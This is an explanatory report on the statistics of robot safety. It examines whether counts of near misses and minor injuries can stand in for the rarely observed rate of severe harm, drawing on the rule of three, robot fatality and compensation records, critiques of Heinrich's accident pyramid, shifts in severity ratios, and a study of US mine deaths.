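# Minor incidents as statistical precursors of severe robot harm

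## Why use minor incidents to judge a robot's risk of severe harm?

Robots that share space with people sometimes hurt them, usually slightly, as when a warehouse vehicle clips a heel or an arm bumps a shoulder. Deaths and crippling injuries are so rare that a manufacturer can run hundreds of machines for years without seeing one, which makes it hard to measure their rate and to show that the machines are safe. Safety engineers have long tried to solve this problem by using minor incidents, which are common, to estimate the risk of severe ones. If one hand is crushed for every hundred bumps, for example, engineers can estimate the number of crushed hands by counting bumps. This inference is popular, but it is much less clear that it holds for robots, especially those whose behaviour comes from training data.

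Studies define minor incidents and severe harm differently, so this report uses the following definitions. A *near miss* is an unplanned event that caused no harm but could have done so with a small change in timing, position or force, such as a kitchen robot dropping a cup that bounces a hand's breadth from someone's bare foot. A *minor incident* is either a near miss or an event that caused only slight injury or damage, such as a bruise from the robot's arm or a broken cup. *Severe harm* means death, or an injury that is permanent or life-threatening, such as a crushed hand that never regains its grip. A protective stop, in which a separate safety system halts the arm because a person has come too close, is a near miss if the arm was about to hit the person, but not if the person merely walked past an oversensitive scanner.

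*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents could occur, such as robot-hours or miles driven. Dividing events by exposure gives a rate. The *severity ratio* is the number of minor incidents per severe one in a given set of records. A *learned policy* is a controller trained on data to map sensor input to actions, whereas older robots follow rules that engineers wrote by hand.

### What a clean record proves

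Take a robot model that has run for $T$ hours without severely injuring anyone. Suppose that severe injuries happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

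$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} = \frac{2.996}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for separate trials as well as for hours, with $n$ trials in place of $T$. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn, gives the exact form for trials, $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which comes to 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. So 50 successful cup handovers don't rule out a robot that fails about one time in 17.

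The rule comes from medicine. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, credit it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, directed it at surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in their series of keyhole operations. They pointed out that a complication a surgeon has not yet seen may still occur.

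A fleet of 500 robots of one model, each working 4,000 hours a year (roughly two shifts), accumulates 2 million hours a year. If a whole year passes without severe harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,000,000, or 1.5 severe injuries per million robot-hours. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate of 1.5 has not been ruled out, and at that rate the fleet would severely injure three people every year. Showing a rate below one per 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a severe injury, or 15 years for this fleet. A fleet of 7,500 could do it in one year, but that would put 7,500 robots among people before they had been shown to be safe.

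Even 15 years is optimistic, because it assumes no severe injuries. A single one raises the upper bound to about 4.7/$T$ and the requirement to some 47 million hours, or nearly 24 years. A robot that only just meets the target will also very likely fail the test. At exactly one severe injury per 10 million hours, the fleet would average three in 15 years, with a one-in-twenty chance of none. For an even chance of no severe injuries in that time, the robot's rate must be less than a quarter of the target.

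The bound also depends on which hours are counted. If people come within reach of these robots for a twentieth of their running time, the fleet gathers only 100,000 hours of relevant exposure in its first year, and the bound per hour of that exposure is 30 per million. *Physical AI* warns that such bounds do not establish robustness to distribution shifts, that is, to conditions unlike the tested ones. The robot must also stay the same, so a company that retrains its learned policy every few months has, strictly speaking, to start counting hours from zero each time.

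Quigley and colleagues consider the rule of three, 3/$T$, too pessimistic for many purposes. They call it a worst case and propose $2/(5n)$ as a best estimate when nothing has happened yet. For the example fleet, that gives 0.2 per million hours after one year and reaches the target after two years instead of fifteen. This seems sensible for choosing between two hospital procedures, which is the use they had in mind, but it is a weak demonstration of safety. A robot three times worse than the target would still have about a 30% chance of going two years without severe harm, and would then pass.

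*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and that an analyst who has observed no events should use whatever other information exists: "It is better to be candid than conservative". For a robot fleet, minor incidents are the obvious source of that information.

### How few severe injuries there are to count

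The standard American count of robot-related deaths comes from the federal National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) confirmed 41 deaths in 26 years by searching a national census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and reading the accident descriptions. That is about 1.6 deaths a year, and the rate changed little. There were seven in the first six years, then nine, nine, seven and nine in successive five-year periods. NIOSH's overview page, *Robotics in the Workplace*, still gave 41 in June 2026.

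Layne believes the true number is higher than 41, since the search could find only accidents whose descriptions contained the right words. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) quotes an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for 1992–2015, about 50% more over a shorter period. A broader definition of "robot" may explain the difference. Layne writes that no unambiguous definition exists and that the official injury codes have no category for robots alone. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, a post about the agency's fatality investigations, also notes the lack of a standard classification. Both numbers are tiny, and nobody can turn either into a rate without knowing how many hours people spent near robots.

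Winfield and colleagues cite a study that found 25 severe accidents, three of them fatal, in Finland between 1989 and 2006, in a country with about 6,000 robots. If all 6,000 had run 4,000 hours a year throughout, that would be one severe accident per 17 million robot-hours. The hours are a guess, and the fleet was probably smaller in the early years, which would make the rate higher. Still, the estimate suggests that ordinary factory robots have roughly one severe accident per 10 million hours, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of a new robot.

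Less severe injuries are far easier to find. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 injury claims, of which 917 involved only medical care or at most a week off work and one involved a death.

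None of these records transfers easily to a new model. Most of the deaths Layne counted involved traditional industrial robots; 34 of the 41 involved stationary machines, and in 24 cases the accident description mentioned maintenance. In a typical case a worker entered the robot's cell without cutting the power, and the arm moved. Household robots don't work in cells, and their hazards can be different. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026), discuss machines that use a learned policy to carry out instructions given in everyday language. The hazards they list include handing uncut blueberries to an infant and leaving plastic on a stove, which factory records don't cover. When such a robot first goes on sale, it has no hours of use, so $T$ is zero and 3/$T$ gives no upper bound on its rate of severe injury.

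The maker also can't simply test until the number is good enough. Sinha and colleagues point out that real-world safety testing is slow, costly and itself unsafe. They expect makers to rely on simulation, question-and-answer benchmarks and small hardware trials, but small hardware trials have the same limit as before, 5.8% after fifty attempts.

### A warning or a substitute

Engineers can use a minor incident as a *warning*. A dropped cup, for example, can lead them to a gripper that loses friction when wet, and they change the gripper. One good case is enough, so they don't need to know how many cups fall per hour or how many falls go unreported. Airlines and hospitals routinely work this way, and Winfield and colleagues want the same for robots. They describe local investigators who look into events such as a rejected take-off after a badly specified maintenance procedure caused a technical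 failure. Nobody was hurt, and the investigators aim to learn from the event before somebody is. Robotics has little investigation of this kind yet. Winfield and colleagues knew of one case, in which a shopping-mall security robot bruised a child's leg, only because a national newspaper had reported it.

The other use of minor incidents is as a statistical *substitute* for data on severe harm. An evaluator divides the number of minor incidents by exposure, applies a severity ratio to estimate a rate of severe harm that nobody has observed, and uses that rate to claim that the robot is safe enough.

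People switch, without noticing, between using minor incidents as warnings and using them to estimate the rate of severe injury, though the two uses make opposite demands on reporting. A safety manager who wants warnings is glad when reports double. A company that bases its safety claim on the same reports sees its estimated rate of severe injury double, so it has a reason to want fewer reports. The two uses also require different standards of proof. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, sorts safety evidence into formal (a proof from stated assumptions), statistical (a probability with a confidence bound) and empirical (observed behaviour without any such guarantee), and assesses what claim each study's evidence justifies. A large collection of investigated near misses is empirical evidence, and can be very good evidence of that kind, but adding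 more near misses does not make it statistical.

Few would dispute that minor incidents are good warnings, but people disagree about using their rate as a substitute for the rate of severe harm. That substitution requires a known, stable relation between the two rates and shared causes behind minor incidents and severe harm.

The relation is usually expressed as a severity ratio, which for robots varies widely with the source of the records. Winfield and colleagues supply three sets: a keyword search of accident reports from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator; the Finnish study; and a survey of reports on robotic surgery. Ohio's records are a fourth set.

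| Records | Non-fatal injuries | Deaths | Non-fatal injuries per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA accident reports with the keyword "robot", from 1984 | 14 | 29 | 0.5 |
| Severe robot accidents in Finland, 1989–2006 | 22 | 3 | 7 |
| Reports on robotic surgery in the US, 2000–2013 | 1,391 | 144 | 10 |
| Robot-related compensation claims in Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,075 | 1 | 1,075 |

Most of that spread must come from what each office collects. A compensation system pays for injuries as minor as sprained wrists, while accident reports to a regulator lean towards severe ones. But even within one set of records, the ratio depends on the definition of severe harm. Ohio had 917 medical-only claims, one death and six people left permanently unable to work, or 131 medical-only claims for each severe case. If "severe" includes any permanent injury, the 70 claims for permanent partial disability also count,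 and the ratio drops to 12 to 1. Someone who saw ten medical-only injuries on a new robot would predict 0.08 severe ones under the first definition and 0.8 under the second.

Suresh and colleagues also found that medical-only claims in Ohio fell by 48% over the twenty years, while claims with eight or more days off work fell by 61%. The number of medical-only claims per longer-absence claim therefore rose by about a third.

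The method is also partly circular, because estimating a severity ratio requires enough severe injuries to count, and there are hardly any. Seven severe cases in Ohio are compatible with a long-run ratio anywhere from about 64 to about 330. A new robot model has no severe cases, so its maker has to borrow a ratio from other machines and assume it applies.

One option is to calculate the link between minor incidents and severe harm instead of borrowing it from elsewhere. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) does this on a small scale for software that predicts where a person's body will be. A wrong prediction is dangerous only if the robot also touches the person. The paper therefore bounds the probability of a wrong prediction using test recordings, bounds the probability of contact after a wrong prediction using simulated people, and combines the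 two. This treats wrong predictions as a substitute measure for contact, not injury, and its validity depends on the simulation.

Shared causes matter because engineers keep changing the robot, and a ratio measured before a change may not hold after it. If padding the arm halves the number of bruises, the old ratio also halves the estimate of crushed hands. But if hands are crushed when technicians reach into jammed machines, the padding has not reduced that risk. The *common-cause hypothesis* rules this out by assuming that minor and severe accidents arise from the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other. It fails if there is a *severe-only cause*, which produces severe harm without first producing minor incidents.

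Robot accident records give some reason to doubt that minor incidents indicate the risk of severe harm. In 32 of the 41 deaths Layne studied, the victim came into direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. In Ohio, at least 202 of the 1,076 claims involved a robot with no power, and 222 were for overexertion, such as a back strained from lifting robot parts. Counting strained backs probably reveals little about the risk of being crushed by a moving arm. The best-known severity ratio, Herbert Heinrich's 300-29-1, comes from industrial accidents of the 1920s, before industrial robots existed.

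## What is Heinrich's safety pyramid, and do its ratios hold?

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers Insurance Company until 1956, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931 and revised it in 1941, 1950 and 1959. The book gives a ratio of 300 harmless accidents to 29 minor injuries to one major injury. Safety trainers have drawn this ratio ever since as a triangle or pyramid, with the harmless accidents at the base and the major injury at the tip.

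### What Heinrich counted

Heinrich counted accidents, including those that hurt nobody. His 1929 paper for insurance actuaries, *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, explains why by separating cause, accident and injury. For example, a worker knowingly does something unsafe (the cause), collides with a fixed object as a result (the accident) and breaks an arm (the injury). Heinrich thought engineers had to know the causes before they could prevent accidents, and he complained that insurers' codes recorded machines instead. If a worker took the guard off a lathe against instructions and hurt himself, a clerk filed the case under lathes and gears, and the statistics left out the ignored instruction. Heinrich wrote that the severity of the injury mattered to people who set premiums but was "of little use in accident prevention".

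In the 1931 edition of his book, Heinrich estimated that "in a unit group of 330 accidents", 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one ends in "a major or lost-time case". *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) collects the wording from all four editions.

The top of Heinrich's pyramid is a major injury, which he defined as any case reported to an insurer or to the state compensation commissioner. He kept this definition almost unchanged through all four editions. Many people take the top to mean a death or a maiming, but Heinrich noted that most major injuries are not deaths, fractures or amputations, and that some caused no lost working time. A minor injury is a scratch, bruise or cut of the kind that needs first aid. A no-injury accident, which is close to a near miss, is an unplanned event, such as a slip or a flying object, that could have caused injury or damage.

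His top category therefore includes many events that count as minor incidents. All 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio would belong in it, but only 77, about one in 14, involved death or permanent injury. If Heinrich's ratio held for the accidents behind those claims, each case of severe harm would correspond to about 4,600 accidents rather than 330. If severe harm included only the seven cases of death or permanent inability to work, the figure would be about 51,000.

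In one of Manuele's examples of the confusion this causes, a safety director told him that his company had confirmed the ratio, because in one year it had one death and 30 injuries with days off work. All 31 belong in Heinrich's top category, "major" injuries. Rebbitt's *Pyramid Power* (2014) reproduces a 2003 ConocoPhillips pyramid with one death above 30 lost-workday cases, 300 recordable injuries, 3,000 near hits and 300,000 risky behaviours. The two largest numbers are estimates, and every number below the death is a three followed by zeros, which real counts rarely are. Heinrich would probably have classed the top three levels, 331 cases, as major.

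### Later pyramids

In the 1960s Frank Bird, an American safety specialist, analysed 1.7 million accident reports from almost 300 companies. He counted 600 events with no injury or damage, 30 accidents that only damaged property and 10 minor injuries for each serious injury, a ratio of 600-30-10-1. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, later used the Labour Force Survey, a national household survey, to calculate ratios that start from a death. Rebbitt lists these and two other British studies.

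| Pyramid | Records behind it | Ratio, most severe first |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich, 1931 | A study of "over 5,000 cases", according to the 1959 edition | 1 major injury : 29 minor : 300 without injury |
| Bird, 1969 | 1.7 million reports, almost 300 companies | 1 major injury : 10 minor : 30 damage only : 600 without loss |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 50 plants of one multinational in 12 countries | 1 major injury : 19 minor : 175 damage only or near miss |
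| Tye, 1975 | 2,000 enterprises | 1 death : 3 minor injuries : 50 first aid : 80 damage only : 400 without injury |
| HSE, 1990 | Labour Force Survey | 1 death : 280 major injuries : 1,320 with three or more days off : 1,975 minor |
| HSE, 1995–96 | Labour Force Survey | 1 death : 207 major injuries : 1,402 with three or more days off : 2,754 minor |

These ratios are hard to read as estimates of a single number. Bird found 10 minor injuries per major one, Fletcher 19 and Heinrich 29. For each case at the top level, Tye's study has 53 less severe injuries and HSE's later one has 4,363. Rebbitt's table lists Tye's top-level case as a death, but one death for every 53 injuries is so far from the national figures that either the label is wrong or the enterprises Tye studied recorded very few of their injuries.

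HSE's ratio also changed between its two counts, from about 12 lesser injuries for each death or major injury in 1990 to 20 in 1995–96. Rebbitt concludes that the ratios shift over time and may differ between organisations, though he acknowledges that definitions may differ too.

### Four claims in one picture

Someone who cites the pyramid may mean any of four things:

1. Severe accidents are rarer than minor ones.
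2. The ratio between them is fixed.
3. Minor and severe accidents have the same causes, which is the common-cause hypothesis.
4. Cutting minor accidents by some percentage cuts severe ones by the same percentage.

Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, divides the pyramid in nearly the same way, and distinguishes using it to describe past accidents from using it to predict future ones. Instead of the fixed ratio, he lists the assumption that all minor injuries have the same potential to be serious, which would largely explain a fixed ratio if it were true.

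Heinrich claimed that severe accidents are rarer than minor ones, and that the main causes of no-injury accidents are "in average cases, identical" with those of major injuries. Manuele mostly blames the teachers and practitioners who built on the ratio for the belief that preventing minor incidents reduces serious ones proportionally. According to Rebbitt, Bird and his co-author George Germain make that claim in their textbook *Practical Loss Control Leadership*. But *Who Was HW Heinrich, What Did He Do* notes Bird's warning that ratios differ between workplaces and over time.

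Bird's two statements can both be true. Severe incidents fall in proportion to minor ones as long as a workplace's own ratio stays constant while its managers make it safer, even if the ratio differs elsewhere. A company that applies a severity ratio from elsewhere to a new robot also needs the ratio to be the same in both settings.

*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) describes a pyramid shape in most countries' accident statistics, including those of the European Union, with severe accidents rarer than minor ones. Particular hazards can depart from this pattern. In confined spaces such as tanks, a 1991 count found only about 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death.

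None of the other three claims follows from this. Patient-safety researchers have illustrated this with an imaginary game of Russian roulette. A revolver has one live round, two blanks and three empty chambers, so over many games deaths, powder burns and harmless clicks occur in the ratio 1:2:3. If someone tries to make the game safer by removing one blank, powder burns fall by half but deaths do not change.

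Every outcome in that game starts with a trigger pull, so a shared cause does not guarantee that a safety measure will cut minor and severe harm in proportion. The effect depends on where the measure acts. Playing half as often would halve both burns and deaths, whereas removing a blank changes only what can follow the trigger pull. Halving the hours that people spend near a robot arm resembles playing less often, while padding the arm is more like removing the blank.

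Most workplaces also have several kinds of accident at once, and these differ in *conditional severity*, the probability that an incident of a given kind ends in severe harm. If $n_k$ is the number of incidents of kind $k$ and $p_k$ is their conditional severity, the expected number of severe cases is

$$S = \sum_k n_k\,p_k$$

In a hypothetical warehouse, robots clip 10,000 heels a year, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of severe harm, and people reach into jammed machines 100 times a year, each with a one-in-20 chance. The expected number of severe cases is 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 a year. Halving the heel clips cuts all incidents by about 50% but severe harm by only 1%. Halving the reaches into jammed machines cuts severe harm by 49% but all incidents by only 0.5%, which a manager watching the total would hardly notice.

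Reducing minor errors could even be harmful. The patient-safety researchers suggest that surgical trainees who see fewer small mistakes also have fewer chances to watch an experienced surgeon correct them, and may later handle their own mistakes worse. They have no data to support this possibility.

### The lost records and the reply that Heinrich was misread

Manuele tried to find the research behind the 300-29-1 ratio and failed. Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told him that its two new authors had relied entirely on the earlier editions. In the first three editions, Heinrich described his source only as "a most interesting and absorbing study". The figure of over 5,000 cases first appeared in 1959, 28 years after the ratio. Popular accounts often credit the ratio to 75,000 accident reports (12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 cases from plant owners). In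 the passages Manuele quotes, however, Heinrich used those reports to support a different claim, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents.

Manuele doubts that a database supporting the ratio ever existed. If 5,000 cases split 300-29-1, more than 4,500 of them injured nobody, and few firms would have kept files on those. Heinrich himself wrote that there were few existing data on minor injuries, "to say nothing of no-injury accidents". The same split gives only about 15 major injuries. Even with perfect records, a count of 15 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from one in 200 accidents to one in 600, so 300-29-1 could only have been a rough figure.

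Heinrich also kept changing what the ratio was supposed to describe, although its numbers stayed the same, judging by Manuele's quotations from him. In 1931 he wrote that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". In 1941 he dropped that and called them similar and of the same kind. By 1950 he also described them as "involving the same person". He explained none of these changes and mentioned no new data. Critics sometimes say that the ratio itself changed, and *Examining the foundation*, an article in the US National Safety Council's magazine *Safety+Health*, reports Manuele's objection that way.

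The later wording makes the ratio much harder to believe. Manuele imagines a construction worker who rides a hoist to the tenth floor and backs into an unguarded opening. Taken literally, the ratio gives him a 10 in 11 chance of escaping injury. The ratio could still hold as an average over all industry, which would include many stumbles on level ground, but not for accidents "of the same kind."

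Manuele also objects that Heinrich told readers an unsafe act happens several hundred times *before* a serious injury. A ratio doesn't give the order of events. If each accident independently had a 1 in 330 chance of being major, a worker would have about a 60% chance of a major injury in the first 300 accidents, and even the first accident could be major.

In Heinrich's defense, the safety writer Paul Difford, whom Rebbitt cites, points out that nobody has produced evidence that Heinrich was wrong. That is true, because nobody can check his ratios without the records, but it gives engineers no reason to use the ratios. Difford himself disputes that reducing minor incidents reduces severe ones proportionally, and that all accidents share causes. He also doubts that a universal ratio would apply to any specific industry or company.

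The other reply is that Heinrich never claimed most of what his critics attack. Carsten Busch, a safety adviser with a background in railways, oil and policing, makes the fullest case. In *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, Busch (2019) found that a group of modern safety authors often attribute claims to Heinrich that his work does not support. He accuses them of cherry-picking and suggests that a new movement needed a villain. In *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, Busch (2021) treats fixed ratios, proportional reduction and prediction as separate interpretations of the triangle. According to a review in OHS Professional (2021), Busch prefers to read 1:29:300 as a description of opportunities for prevention.

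Heinrich's text gives Busch's reading considerable support. In the 1931 edition, as Manuele quotes it, Heinrich infers from the ratio "an excellent opportunity to detect and correct unsafe practices before injury occurs". In all four editions, he says that minor injuries offer the most valuable clues to causes. These passages treat minor accidents as warnings, which need no fixed ratio, so Busch's reading clears Heinrich of much of the blame for how others used his numbers. But Heinrich did write that minor and major accidents mostly share causes, and he remains responsible for that claim. The clues in minor injuries help prevent severe ones only to the extent that the causes are shared.

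Neither Manuele's view nor Busch's would justify a manufacturer estimating severe injuries by dividing its count of robot bumps by 329. If Manuele is right, the ratio has no known data behind it, and if Busch is right, Heinrich didn't intend it as a predictor.

### How definitions alone change a ratio

As with the Ohio claims, any severity ratio depends on where "severe" begins. It also depends on which injuries are serious enough to be recorded. HSE's figures for 1995–96 show how much each choice matters, with 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries with three or more days off and 2,754 minor injuries for each death.

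| What counts as severe | What enters the records | Calculation | Minor per severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | All injuries | (207 + 1,402 + 2,754) / 1 | 4,363 |
| Deaths and major injuries | All injuries | (1,402 + 2,754) / 208 | 20 |
| Deaths, major injuries and three or more days off | All injuries | 2,754 / 1,610 | 1.7 |
| Deaths and major injuries | Half of the minor injuries go unreported | (1,402 + 1,377) / 208 | 13 |
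| Deaths and major injuries | Only injuries with at least three days off | 1,402 / 208 | 6.7 |

All five rows describe the same workers in the same year. Changing the definition of "severe" changes the ratio by a factor of more than 2,500. Even when "severe" is fixed as major injuries or deaths, a stricter reporting rule cuts the ratio to a third. A robot maker could therefore go wrong by applying a ratio to incidents counted under a different rule. Suppose a company logs every bruise its robots cause and has recorded 40. Using the ratio of 20, it would expect two deaths or major injuries. Using the 6.7 from an office that ignores short absences, it would expect six.

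Some kinds of harm have no natural categories. A robot arm's sensors might log the peak force of every contact with a person, from a light touch upwards. These forces form a continuous scale, so an analyst can get any ratio by choosing where to draw two lines. To reproduce Heinrich's ratios, the analyst calls everything below the 90.9th percentile harmless (300/330) and everything above the 99.7th major (329/330). This works for both a gentle robot and a lethal one. Patient-safety researchers make the same point about birth weights, where the proportions of babies classed as normal, underweight and grossly underweight depend on the cut-offs.

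The problem also appears in real data. ISHN's *The safety triangle* reports that a result on injuries in American mines failed to hold once researchers used the regulator's predefined severity categories.

### Ratios in records with consistent categories

A fixed ratio might still show up if everyone counted incidents the same way. Some people in hospital safety hoped it would, because they could then evaluate new measures by counting harmless errors and estimating the number of harmful ones from that count. Others tested the idea on three sets of records, using a graph called a *triangle plot*. The shares of minor, moderate and severe incidents in a set of records add up to one, so a single point in an equilateral triangle can represent all three. Each corner stands for one category, and the closer the point is to a corner, the larger that category's share. If the ratio were fixed, every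 set of records would land on the same point, apart from chance variation.

The points for hospital emergency departments scatter widely across the triangular plot. The data combine case records and death certificates, and sort patients by type of accident and by whether they were treated and sent home, admitted, or died. Self-inflicted gunshot wounds lie far towards the corner for deaths, while other kinds of injury lie elsewhere. This scatter would be expected if conditional severity differs between kinds of accident, and it rules out a single ratio for all of them.

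The ratios also varied across eleven studies of medication errors. The researchers excluded studies that relied on voluntary reports, which miss many errors and may favour serious ones. Even so, the 95% confidence region around the overall average did not overlap with the region for any single study. The studies probably used different criteria for severity, which weakens this evidence against a constant ratio. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that a ratio that depends on the criteria is not constant. That is a good reason not to borrow a ratio from another hospital, but it is little help in judging whether one hospital, counting the same way every year, would see a stable ratio.

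British road accidents are the best test of whether the ratios are fixed. The police record every injury accident reported to them on a standard form, which leaves little room for local differences in recording. The years 1993 to 2003 lie close together on the triangle plot, but an enlarged view shows a steady drift. The share of serious accidents shrank from year to year and the share of slight ones grew, while the share of fatal ones stayed roughly constant. The data include too many accidents for chance to explain this change.

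The road figures partly support the pyramid, though. Because the share of injury accidents that were fatal stayed roughly constant, estimating Britain's road deaths from the total number of injury accidents would have worked fairly well throughout those years. The same method would have increasingly overestimated serious injuries. Within one set of records, the ratio can therefore be stable at one level of severity and shift at the next, and the 1993 figures would not have shown in advance which ratio would hold.

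Differences between industries are far larger. Rebbitt uses figures from HSE's 1994 report to compare how many accidents without injury occur for each injury serious enough that the employer must report it. There were 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction, a 28-fold range. (His table also lists 48 for food manufacturing, but this is probably a misprint, since his summary ratio for that industry requires about 144.) Robots in factories, hospitals and construction would presumably need different ratios as well.

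Ratios based on US lost-workday figures vary between industries. Rebbitt cites an earlier comparison by Manuele in which industries had between 1.38 and 2.70 total injuries and illnesses for each lost-workday case. This range looks steadier than it is because the total includes the lost-workday cases themselves. Without them, industries had between 0.38 and 1.70 lesser injuries and illnesses per lost-workday case, a more than fourfold difference even though they used the same categories. Both categories are also far less serious than severe harm.

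Rebbitt recommends that each organisation build its own pyramid. He thinks most companies with 500 or more employees have enough data, and he suggests comparing a rolling twelve months with the company's history. The company would track ratios such as near-miss reports to injuries, or lost-time cases to other injuries, and investigate when one crosses an upper or lower limit. A contractor with an unusual ratio may be misclassifying its incidents. This approach seems sensible for a robot fleet. If near-miss reports per bruise suddenly halve after a software update, either staff have stopped reporting or the robot now behaves differently, and the operator should know about either. But an operator of 500 robots will usually have no severe injuries in its own history to put at the top of its pyramid.

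### American injuries fell much faster than deaths

National trends are the most direct test of the proportional claim. If cutting minor accidents cut severe ones by the same proportion, injury and death rates would fall together. *Three Keys to Preventing Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (American Society of Safety Professionals, 2021) cites federal statistics showing that non-fatal workplace injuries fell by 68.5% between 1992 and 2019, while fatal ones fell by only 30%. These are probably declines in the rate per worker. The number of deaths in 2019 was 5,333, the highest since 2007.

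If the ratio of injuries to deaths had stayed at its 1992 value, the death rate would have fallen with the injury rate to 31.5% of its 1992 level by 2019. It fell only to 70%, which is 2.2 times the predicted level. Anyone who judged safety by injuries alone would have thought workplaces were safer than they were.

Serious nonfatal injuries show a milder version of the same pattern. *Getting Off the Plateau* (2018) reports that deaths stayed in a narrow range for several years, while serious injuries fell in number but grew as a share of compensation claims. Manuele cites insurance data for 1999 to 2003 in which claims worth $10,000 to $50,000 fell about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell a fifth as much. In Ohio's robot-related claims, however, longer absences fell faster than medical-only cases. This is also a problem for a fixed ratio, because the direction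 of its error is unknown in advance.

The national gap doesn't prove that preventing minor injuries is useless against severe ones. Part of the apparent progress may be due to missing reports. Rebbitt cites two critics, Lessin and McQuinston, who consider poor reporting the main reason that injury and death rates diverged. Sprained wrists are easier to leave out of the statistics than deaths, so if employers reported fewer sprains every year, the injury rate would fall without anyone being safer. The mix of jobs may have changed as well, and a shift towards work with fewer sprains but similar risks of death would also widen the gap.

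Each of these explanations, though, damages the proportional claim about as much as a real divergence would. An evaluator who uses minor injuries as a substitute for severe ones sees only the reported injuries, and can't tell from the count whether the workplace became safer or only the reporting changed. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) offers a stronger defence of the pyramid, reporting that lower-severity incidents in US mines can predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats. That is compatible with everything above, since a mine with more injuries than its neighbours may well be more dangerous even if nobody can say by what factor.

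## Do workplaces with more minor accidents go on to have more deaths?

Minor accidents can help predict deaths even where the ratio between them varies from place to place. An inspector can use injury counts to decide which of two quarries to visit first, without knowing how many injuries correspond to one death. The mining result in *Heinrich Revisited* is of this kind. It rests on Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), the strongest evidence that minor accidents predict deaths.

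### 27,446 American mines

Yorio and Moore used the records of the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the US mine regulator. Mines must report deaths, injuries that need more than first aid, and certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, even if nobody is hurt. The data cover 2000 to 2012 and the 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years. For each mine, they counted one year's incidents and checked whether anyone died there the next year. They found 668 mine-years (one mine in one year) with at least one death. Judging by how long the mines stayed active, that is roughly one mine-year in 280.

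They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = B_0 + B_1 n$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a mine has a death next year, and $n$ is its number of incidents of one class this year. Each extra incident multiplies the odds of a death, $P/(1-P)$, by $e^{B_1}$, the odds ratio. Because deaths are rare, the odds almost equal the probability, so with an odds ratio of 1.10, each extra incident is associated with about a 10% higher chance of a death. Ten extra incidents are associated with a chance about $1.10^{10}$, or 2.6, times as high.

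Yorio and Moore first ran the model for each class of incident alone. They then put all four classes into one model, along with the logarithm of hours worked.

| Incident in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio alone (95% interval) | Odds ratio with hours and the other classes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 (4.84–9.09) | 1.37 (1.05–1.82) |
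| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 (1.07–1.14) | 1.01 (0.99–1.02) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 (1.12–1.26) | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | 1.08 (1.04–1.12) | 1.02 (1.01–1.03) |

Each class of incident predicts deaths when considered alone, and permanently disabling injuries predict them very strongly. The effects shrink in the combined model, and chance could easily explain its odds ratios for the two middle classes, which make up 86% of all incidents.

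Most of the shrinkage comes from the size of the mines. Mines that went on to have a death averaged 5.48 lost-day injuries in the year before, about ten times the 0.53 at other mines. Per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people), the averages were 3.62 and 1.70, only about a twofold gap. Larger mines have more workers who could be injured or killed. In the combined model, doubling the hours worked raises the odds of a death by about 70%, as much as 27 extra near misses would. The two middle classes also tend to rise and fall together (correlation 0.66), which makes it hard for the model to separate their effects.

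The small numbers in the last column may understate the real link. Mines with more working hours have more minor injuries, so a model that controls for hours can remove some of the effect it is meant to measure. *Heinrich Revisited* therefore treats the two sets of results as lower and upper bounds. An extra lost-day or other reportable injury would then raise the chance of a death by at least zero and at most 10 to 19%.

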